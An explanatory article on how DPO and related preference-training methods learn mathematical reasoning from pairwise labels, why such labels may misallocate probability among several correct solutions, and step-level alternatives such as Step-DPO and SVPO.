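# Preference pairs and multiple correct reasoning paths: what pairwise labels miss and the finer-grained alternatives

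## How models learn reasoning from preference pairs

Preference training methods improve a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. They shift the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Developers first applied these methods to tasks such as summarization and dialogue, where people find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to write an ideal one. Developers later extended them to mathematics and programming, where a response is a chain of steps and a program can check the final answer. Critics object that one label per pair provides too little information about such a chain.

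### Paths, prefixes and policies

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to the state to form the new state. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the policy defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

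A reasoning path is the sequence of steps a model writes to get from a problem to an answer. How a response is divided into steps is a convention. For example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split responses at blank lines. A prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far. A rollout is one response, or one completion of a prefix, sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, two rollouts from the same prompt can take quite different paths.

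A small problem shows how. Ten people are in a room, and each shakes hands once with every other. How many handshakes take place? Here are three paths that a model might write:

| Path | First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (sum) | The first person shakes 9 hands, the second shakes 8 new ones, and so on down to 1. | 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 | 45, correct |
| H (halve) | Each of 10 people can be paired with 9 others, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. | Every handshake appears twice among them, so 90 / 2 = 45. | 45, correct |
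| W (wrong) | The same as in H. | There are 90 handshakes. | 90, wrong |

S and H are both correct, though they share no steps. W has the same correct first step as H, which counts 90 ordered pairs. Its second step is wrong because it counts each ordered pair as a separate handshake.

### From preferences to rewards

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies the rating of chess players. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

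$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Only the difference matters: add 100 to both rewards and every prediction stays the same.

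Given a reward, the next task is to find a policy that earns a lot of it. Pushing for reward alone is risky, since a learned reward is accurate only for text like the text it came from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

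The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. (Training also averages over prompts, which the formula leaves out.) The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

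It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

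Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces only the three handshake paths, S with probability 0.2, H with 0.3 and W with 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces S 29% of the time, H 44% and W 27%, at a KL divergence of 0.11. Halving $\beta$ lowers W to 12% and raises the divergence to 0.33. The ratio of S to H stays at two to three because both get the same reward, so the formula scales their probabilities by the same factor.

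### The DPO loss

For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. Developers used to work around this in two stages, fitting a separate reward model to the comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They turned the solution around so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

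$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which is the same in both, cancels. This leaves the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. In the handshake example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives S an implicit reward of 0.38 and W one of −0.62. These differ from the true rewards of 1 and 0, but the difference between them is still 1.

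With the implicit reward in the place of $r$, the policy can learn from preference pairs directly. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser). The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the label, computed from the policy's own implicit rewards. Training lowers its average over all pairs.

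Suppose H is chosen and W is rejected, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to generate H and half as likely to generate W. The implicit rewards are then $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.069$ and $-0.069$. The margin is 0.139, $\sigma(0.139)$ is about 0.535, and the loss is about 0.626. In practice the margin can be much larger, because a response may have hundreds of tokens and small changes in their probabilities multiply.

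The gradient of the loss sets the direction of each update. One term pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up, and another pushes the log-probability of the rejected response down. Both terms are multiplied by a weight that grows as the implicit reward of the rejected response rises relative to that of the chosen one. In the example, this weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.465 after the change. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the model's output can degenerate.

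The margin, which is the difference between two implicit rewards, is also a sum over steps, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, each given the prefix before it. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) point out in *TPO* that steps shared by two responses contribute nothing to the margin. H and W open with the same text after the same problem, so their first step cancels and the whole margin comes from the second, where H halves and W stops. S and W share no steps, so the margin between them includes every step of both.

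### Where reasoning pairs come from

The original DPO experiments covered film reviews, summaries and dialogue. For reasoning, an answer check usually replaces the human judge. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to sample 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A solution scored 1 if its final answer matched the dataset's and 0 otherwise, and nobody checked the steps. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, ten pairs per problem. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct group in case the model had found none, and dropped problems with no wrong solution. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs for a round of training. The newly trained model then generated the solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference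 policy.

For the handshake problem, the recipe would produce pairs that rank either S or H above W. It would never pair S with H, because both score 1.

Over four rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. The training loss combined DPO with a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen solution a high probability. On the pairs from the first round, this combination reached 73.1%, whereas plain DPO reached 61.8%. The extra term may help because the DPO loss depends only on the margin. A policy that halves the probability of H and cuts that of W to an eighth has the same loss, 0.626, as the policy in the worked example, though it now writes the correct solution less often. Pang and colleagues observed that under plain DPO, the probability of chosen solutions fell while the margin kept growing.

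Some developers skip the answer check and rely on the difference between two models. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took chosen responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, without verifying either. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs did about as well in mathematics as one trained on answer-checked pairs written by a much stronger model. In a separate test on 3,500 problems, they tried every combination of right and wrong answers for the chosen and rejected responses. The conventional pairing of a right chosen answer with a wrong rejected one worked best, raising mathematics accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but the worst combination scored only 1.1 points lower.

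DPO can also be one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) trains an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters first by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, then by DPO, and then by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 66.2% to 70.7% after DPO and to 72.5% after reinforcement learning.

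### The value of a step

An answer check grades a finished reasoning path. To grade an unfinished path, or prefix, researchers often use its step value, which is the probability that a given policy will reach a correct answer from that prefix.

Rollouts can estimate this number, which can't be read directly from the model. The policy completes the fixed prefix $N$ times, and if $M$ completions end in the correct answer, the estimate is $M/N$. For example, suppose eight completions start from the first step of H, which finds 90 ordered pairs. If six go on to halve 90 and answer 45, and two stop at 90 as W does, the estimated value is 6/8 = 0.75. This estimate is rough because eight samples are so few. A prefix with a true value of 0.6 would yield six or more correct completions almost a third of the time.

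*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure, also with eight completions, to label steps without human annotators. It distinguished a soft estimate, the share of completions that are correct, from a hard estimate, which is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise. The first step of H has a soft estimate of 0.75 and a hard estimate of 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the same two definitions.

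A step is logically correct if it follows from what came before, but its value depends on what a particular policy is likely to write next. The first step of H is correct regardless of the policy, but its value is 0.75 for the policy above and would be close to 1 for one that never skips the halving step.

A step's value does not always match its correctness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that a logically correct step need not have a higher probability of leading to the right answer. For example, a policy might solve the handshake problem in five of eight attempts but be poor at long sums. If it opens with the first step of S and then gets the addition right only four times in eight, a correct step has lowered its chances from 0.625 to 0.5. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction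 Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a model continuing from an obviously wrong step, fixing the mistake and reaching the correct answer, so the wrong step has a value above zero.

Work on process reward models, which score each step or prefix of a path, calls both quantities step scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses correctness and labels a path by the position of its first error, on the grounds that the correctness of any later step is ambiguous. Under this convention, W gets the label 2, and S and H, which contain no error, both get "none".

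## The argument that a pair cannot represent several correct solutions

A preference pair records which of two whole reasoning paths the judge or the answer check ranked first, which is one bit of information. Critics argue that one bit is too little when a problem has several correct solutions. Their argument combines three claims, which are worth separating because different evidence applies to each.

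One claim is that a pair ranking a correct solution above a wrong one doesn't show how the policy should divide its probability among the correct solutions. For example, the label "S over W" gives no information about H, another correct solution.

Another form of the argument is that a pair forces an order on its two solutions. One must be labeled chosen and the other rejected, since there is no label for "equally good". If S and H are paired, a correct solution is therefore labeled rejected. The answer-checked recipe of Pang and colleagues never creates such a pair, but the unchecked recipe of Lee and colleagues can.

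The remaining claim is that the rejected label penalizes correct steps along with incorrect ones. It applies to every step of W, including the sound first step that H also requires. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same label as a fundamentally flawed one. Liao and colleagues similarly object that one failed solution may contain more correct steps than another, and that DPO cannot use the difference.

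### How rejecting one path can lower another

A model with two forks is enough to show the misplaced blame. At the first fork, the policy either starts the long sum, which leads to S, with probability 0.4, or counts 90 ordered pairs, with probability 0.6. Only counting pairs leads to a second fork, where the policy either halves the count (H) or stops (W), each with probability 0.5. The paths S, H and W therefore have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

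Suppose that one adjustable number controls each fork. The probability of counting pairs is $\sigma(a)$ and the probability of halving is $\sigma(b)$, so that

$$\log P(S) = \log(1-\sigma(a)), \quad \log P(H) = \log\sigma(a) + \log\sigma(b), \quad \log P(W) = \log\sigma(a) + \log(1-\sigma(b))$$

Differentiating gives the effect of a small increase in each number on each log-probability:

| Path | Effect of raising $a$ | Effect of raising $b$ |
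|---|---|---|
| S | −0.6 | 0 |
| H | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| W | +0.4 | −0.5 |

A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction of the chosen path's gradient minus the rejected path's gradient. For S over W this is (−0.6 − 0.4, 0 + 0.5), so $a$ falls by 1 unit and $b$ rises by 0.5. The log-probability of H then changes by 0.4 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15. The same arithmetic for the other paths and pairs gives these changes, all up to a common factor that depends on the step size:

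| Pair | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over W | +0.60 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| H over W | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| S over H | +0.60 | −0.65 | −0.15 |

Training on S over W makes H less likely, although H is correct and no label concerns it. In training on H over W, the shared first step cancels, so $a$ does not move, S keeps its probability, and the update changes only the choice between halving and stopping. In the last row, which shows the forced order, the probability of the correct path H falls much further than that of the wrong path W.

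The −0.15 has three parts. Raising S at the first fork lowers H by 0.24. Rejecting the first step of W lowers it by another 0.16. Rejecting the second step of W raises it by 0.25, because a policy that stops less often halves more often. Rejecting W therefore does penalize its sound first step, but in this example the rejection alone would have raised H slightly. That changes as the policy improves. If the policy already halved nine times in ten, rejecting the second step would raise H by only 0.09, and H would fall by 0.31 in total. In general, rejecting the second step raises H by $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the probability of halving. This increase never exceeds 0.25, so H falls whenever S starts with a probability above 0.25.

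Some of the loss occurs simply because probabilities must sum to one. If each path had its own separate parameter, about 8% of the probability that S gains would still come from H. With the shared first step, 19% comes from H.

A defender could add that the blame is misplaced only if steps are judged by correctness. Counting ordered pairs is a poor opening in terms of step value, because this policy reaches the right answer from there half the time, but always reaches it after starting the sum. The update on S over W does raise overall accuracy, since W loses more than four times as much probability as H.

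### The defenders' reply

The larger reply is that a single update on a single pair is the wrong thing to look at. Training fits rewards to a whole dataset and aims for the reward-weighted version of the reference policy from which DPO derives its loss. In that policy, the ratio between two paths is

$$\frac{\pi^*(S)}{\pi^*(H)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H)}\; e^{(r(S)-r(H))/\beta}$$

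With equal rewards, S and H therefore stay in the ratio 4:3, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the two-fork policy is the reference, $\beta = 0.5$, and the rewards are 1 for S, 1 for H and 0 for W, the best policy produces S with probability 0.54, H with 0.41 and W with 0.05. On this view, it does no harm for a dataset to lack evidence of a difference between S and H, because their ratio then stays the same.

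A dataset also does not need to compare S with H directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a path's win rate against W determines its reward relative to W, so paths with equal win rates against W have equal rewards. For example, if S and H have rewards of 1 and W has a reward of 0, S and H each beat W in 73% of comparisons.

Direct comparisons can express equality too. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define a preference as a probability: the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to the other. If many people compare S with H and half of them choose each, the average loss for a margin $m$ between the implicit rewards is

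$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest at $m = 0$, so the labels pull the policy back to the reference ratio. DPO can represent that outcome. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any set of reward differences the Bradley-Terry model allows, including differences of zero, there is a policy whose implicit rewards match it.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) strengthens the reply. It rewrites the DPO loss, averaged over all possible comparisons, as two terms. The first scores each response individually by its average win rate minus one half. The second keeps the policy near the reference policy and does not depend on the labels. If S and H both beat W and split their own comparisons evenly, they get the same score. A large enough collection of binary labels therefore contains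 a graded signal about single responses.

The fall of H also looks less serious once the dataset includes pairs that label H as better than W. Adding one such pair to the pair S over W changes S by a total of +0.60, H by +0.35 and W by −1.15. In the two-fork model, H rises as long as it is the chosen path in more than about 23% of the pairs.

### When each pair has a single label

The reply holds when rewards are finite and each pair has many labels. Preference datasets for language models seldom meet either condition. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that each pair usually has one annotation, or a few at most.

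When a pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 100%. Azar and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, and that an infinite gap gives the rejected response zero probability under the best policy, however strong the KL penalty. The same thing can happen when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and the fitted gap is again infinite. Fisch and colleagues add that $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this solution, but does not change the solution.

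For a pair like S over H, even a much smaller error is harmful. Suppose the fitted rewards are 1 for S, 0.5 for H and 0 for W. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy produces S with probability 0.73, H with 0.20 and W with 0.07. S is now 3.6 times as likely as H, and the probability of H has fallen from 0.30 before training to 0.20, even though H is correct.

Collecting more labels helps only slowly. When people with no preference give ten labels, the labels split 5 to 5 only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time the split is 7 to 3 or more uneven, which corresponds to a reward gap of at least 0.85. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of that size multiplies the ratio of S to H by more than five.

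Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), a loss that replaces the unbounded reward gap with a fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair, a margin of 1/2 between the implicit rewards. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but a forced pair of S over H has the same target as H over W. If the S–H pair has only one label, IPO's target at $\beta = 0.5$ is exactly the ratio of 3.6 in the example above. Labels in both directions would cancel, as they do in DPO.

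The runaway gap is partly specific to DPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older two-stage method is more robust because, in practice, its separate reward model underfits and so avoids the infinite rewards that would best fit one-sided labels. Fisch and colleagues build on this idea by training the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards matches the difference that an explicit reward model assigns. When the preference data were biased, this method did better than both DPO and IPO.

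When labels are anonymous and judges have to pick a side, collecting more labels does not always show why they are split. Suppose that half the labels favour S over H. Every judge might have a weak and changeable opinion, half the judges might always prefer sums and the other half halving, or every judge might think the two are equal and toss a coin because the form has no box for a tie. All three situations produce the same data, and in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that no test on such data can tell two of them apart better than chance in the worst case.

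Two changes to the labelling would separate them, but only if made together. The first is to have the same judge label the pair twice, so that the covariance between the two labels measures how much of the disagreement is persistent. The second is to let judges abstain or declare a tie, so that the share who do so can be counted directly.

This weakens the claim that evenly split labels indicate indifference but does not overturn it. In all three situations the average gap is zero, so DPO's target would still be the 4:3 ratio. The labels can't show that S and H are equally correct, because two wrong solutions could split the judges just as evenly.

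### Likelihood displacement

So far the chosen response has always gained probability. In real models it often loses some, as Pang and colleagues observed. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately

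$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The margin always grows. But if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer, both log-probabilities can fall together. In the two-fork model this can't happen to S, since its gradient and that of W point in opposing directions. A language model uses the same parameters for all text, and Yuan and colleagues find that the overlap between the gradients grows as the two responses share more tokens. They also report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one.

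In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as training reduces the loss. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and the answer was a single token. After fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. In every run, the probability of the preferred token dropped at some point by at least 0.21.

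In the worst cases, the two answers had nearly the same meaning, and much of the probability moved away from both. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

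To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues use the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far and from which it derives the next token's probabilities. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

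The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition. It is high when the chosen response's overlap with the rejected one exceeds the chosen response's own squared length. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from a general instruction dataset, each taken from one of five points along the range of scores. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability at the low end of the range. Edit distance, which counts how many characters or words differ, did not predict the loss.

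Their main experiment is the best available test of the forced order, although it concerns safety rather than mathematics. They used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to choose which one to label as rejected. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the drop was not due to the particular reward model.

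When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than mixed pairs. Adding a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them less than filtering did.

It is uncertain how far this applies to reasoning. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable and the lost probability may go to another good one. In mathematics few responses are correct, so they expect almost any displacement to do harm. Their theory is also relevant to misplaced blame, because it implies that training puts extra downward pressure on the probability of a response that shares its opening with the rejected one, as H does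 when the rejected path is W.

Discarding similar pairs can remove the most informative ones for reasoning, such as H over W, where the solutions share an opening and have one decisive difference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges filtering out difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and outperformed earlier remedies for displacement on a general instruction dataset.

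### What the loss leaves open

Displacement can occur because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, a property Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. As the margin grows, the weight on the update approaches zero, so training does little to raise the chosen response's probability again if it has fallen.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. Any policy that gives the rejected responses zero probability and the chosen ones nonzero probability then minimises the loss. Such a policy may put nearly all its probability on responses that never appeared in the data.

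The same reasoning again supports the claim that pairs do not determine how probability is divided between S and H. An answer check always ranks S and H above W, so the fitted reward gaps between W and both correct paths are infinite. The difference between two infinite gaps is undefined, so the ratio formula no longer fixes S:H at 4:3. The defenders' optimum requires finite rewards, which answer-checked pairs do not provide. As the probability of W approaches zero, the loss approaches zero for any fixed division between S and H, whether 57 to 43 or 99 to 1.

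The ratio then depends on the course of training. Sampling solutions from the two-fork policy and pairing right with wrong would produce four pairs of S over W for every three of H over W. At the start of training, those seven pairs together change the log-probability of S by +2.4, H by +0.9 and W by −4.1. Both correct paths gain, but S, which was already more likely, gains more. A later section covers experiments on whether this goes as far as mode collapse in real models.

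Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to the term in their rewritten loss that keeps the policy near the reference policy. In theory this term covers every possible response, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the two responses in each labelled pair, where it again depends only on the difference between them. If the full term is restored and an optimal policy exists, that policy gives every unlabelled response the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Responses that win as often as they lose also get this ratio, while those with a positive score get a higher one and those with a negative score get a lower one.

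Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the paper's practical method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), treats all unlabelled responses as a single response whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over. PRO performed as well as DPO or better in the paper's tests. However, it does not control how the unlabelled responses share that remainder, so if H is unlabelled, PRO fixes only the combined probability of H and the other unlabelled responses.

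Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both responses to zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalization in the implicit reward, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair. In the two-fork model, this term would protect H completely, because S could gain only the probability that W lost. In September, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) listed displacement as a critical issue for methods of this type.

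### Pair format or pair construction

Only one of the three claims, that a pair forces an order, is strictly about the format. A label with two values cannot record a tie, and using repeated labels instead takes much more labeling. But the problem arises only when someone pairs two correct solutions, which an answer check can prevent. The method GraphDPO changes the format by adding a tie label.

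A single pair that ranks a correct solution above a wrong one doesn't show how that correct solution compares with other correct ones. Whether this matters depends on the rest of the dataset and on the loss. If rewards are finite, comparing S and H with the same third solution is enough to preserve the ratio of S to H, but nothing guarantees this under plain DPO when the correct solution wins every comparison.

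Misplaced blame comes from giving one label to a whole response, and it also appears in methods that use no pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each problem, checks their answers, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In the two-fork model, its average update has the same direction as the update from the seven pairs above. S gains the most, H gains less, and counting ordered pairs becomes less likely.

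Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in small language models in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each mathematics problem, they sampled eight responses, made one GRPO update from the original parameters, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. That log-probability barely rose for many problems and fell for some. The effect was worst when the wrong responses were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong responses, the log-probability of the correct ones rose much more.

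Removing the penalties altogether lowered average accuracy by 1.3%. It worked better to reduce the penalty only on the tokens of a wrong response that most resembled the reasoning in correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports an extreme case from a model that answers questions with a search tool. Two responses differed only at the end, where one gave "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", but GRPO still pushed them in opposite directions.

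Within a pair, construction can remove this fault, because steps that both responses share cancel. Step-DPO builds its training data on that principle.

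## Keeping pairs but comparing single steps

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue that pairwise comparison is a sound training signal but that developers have applied it to too long a text. They agree with critics that comparing whole solutions penalizes correct steps, since a failed solution to a mathematics problem usually starts well and goes wrong somewhere in the middle. They liken comparing single steps to a teacher pointing out the specific mistake rather than dismissing the entire answer.

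This approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy and the DPO loss. It changes only what is compared, from whole responses to single steps written after a shared prefix.

### How Step-DPO makes a pair

Let $x$ be the problem and $s_{<k}$ the correct steps before step $k$. Write $s_w$ for a correct next step and $s_l$ for an incorrect one. The loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})} \right)$$

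This is the DPO loss with a prefix in place of the prompt and two candidate steps in place of the two responses. The loss does not include anything that comes after either step.

To make the data, Lai and colleagues prompt the model to solve problems with known answers in numbered steps, and keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in each solution, which becomes the rejected step. The model then generates several continuations from the steps before the error. When a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen step. GPT-4 or a person can also remove chosen steps that are wrong despite the right final answer.

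For path W in the handshake problem, the reader would accept the count of 90 ordered pairs and stop at the statement that there are 90 handshakes. Continuations from the count would then supply the correct next step, halving 90.

The resulting dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Lai and colleagues had the model write the chosen steps itself because the reference policy gives a much lower probability to text from another author, and that probability is hard to raise through training. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with GPT-4's corrections raised accuracy from 54.8% to 55.1%, and training with the model's own corrections raised it to 55.8%.

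Step-DPO's new loss changes less than it seems to, because shared steps already cancel in the DPO margin. If two full solutions first differ at step $k$, the steps before $k$ don't affect the plain DPO loss either. Step-DPO's contribution is to build a dataset of such pairs and cut off everything after the compared step. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes Step-DPO as closer to a way of building data than to a truly step-wise loss.

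Even a single step can be too long a unit to compare, as one of Lai and colleagues' sample pairs shows. The solution has reached −2505, and the remaining task is to find the smallest positive number that differs from it by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 = 2520, which is a valid method, but gives the result as 30 instead of 15. Correct arithmetic would have led to the right answer, since 15 − 12 = 3. The chosen step reaches 3 by dividing by 12 and adjusting the remainder. Training on this pair therefore still misplaces some blame, because it pushes the model away from a valid method as well as from the arithmetic error.

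### Step pairs without a judge

Step-DPO relies on GPT-4 or people to find the error. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid this by producing errors deliberately. They take a correct solution, cut it after a randomly chosen step, and let the model write the rest at a raised sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden large increase can produce garbled text. A continuation that ends in a wrong answer becomes the rejected text, and the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen text.

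These pairs show only that the error comes somewhere after the cut. If the model writes two more sound steps before its mistake, training penalizes those steps too. The chosen side is more reliable. In a random sample of 87 solutions with right answers, Lu and colleagues found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. They train on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary whole-solution pairs, which they expect to improve the general form of the solutions. Another method, MDPO, also combines comparisons at several granularities.

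Tree search is another source of pairs. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial solutions in which each node is a step and each branch is a different way to continue. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced SVPO in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran the search on 15,000 training problems, with five candidate next steps at each node. A branch scores 1 if it ends in a right answer, −1 if it ends in a wrong one, and 0 if it is unfinished. A step's value is the average of the scores that the search passes back through it, so it is roughly similar to the step value defined earlier.

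At each point in the tree, SVPO chooses the highest-valued step that leads to at least one right answer. It rejects only steps that never lead to a right answer. Without this restriction, it could reject a valid step merely because another step had a higher value.

The condition can still fail if the search samples too few continuations. Suppose that after counting 90 ordered pairs, a policy halves the count only one time in five. Five continuations from that step would all stop at 90 about a third of the time, and the step would then seem unable to lead to the correct answer.

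SVPO's pairs also don't always share a prefix. Half of the rejected steps are direct alternatives to the chosen step, and the other half come from elsewhere in the tree. Pairs of the second kind compare partial solutions with different earlier steps, as S over W does, so training can again penalize sound steps.

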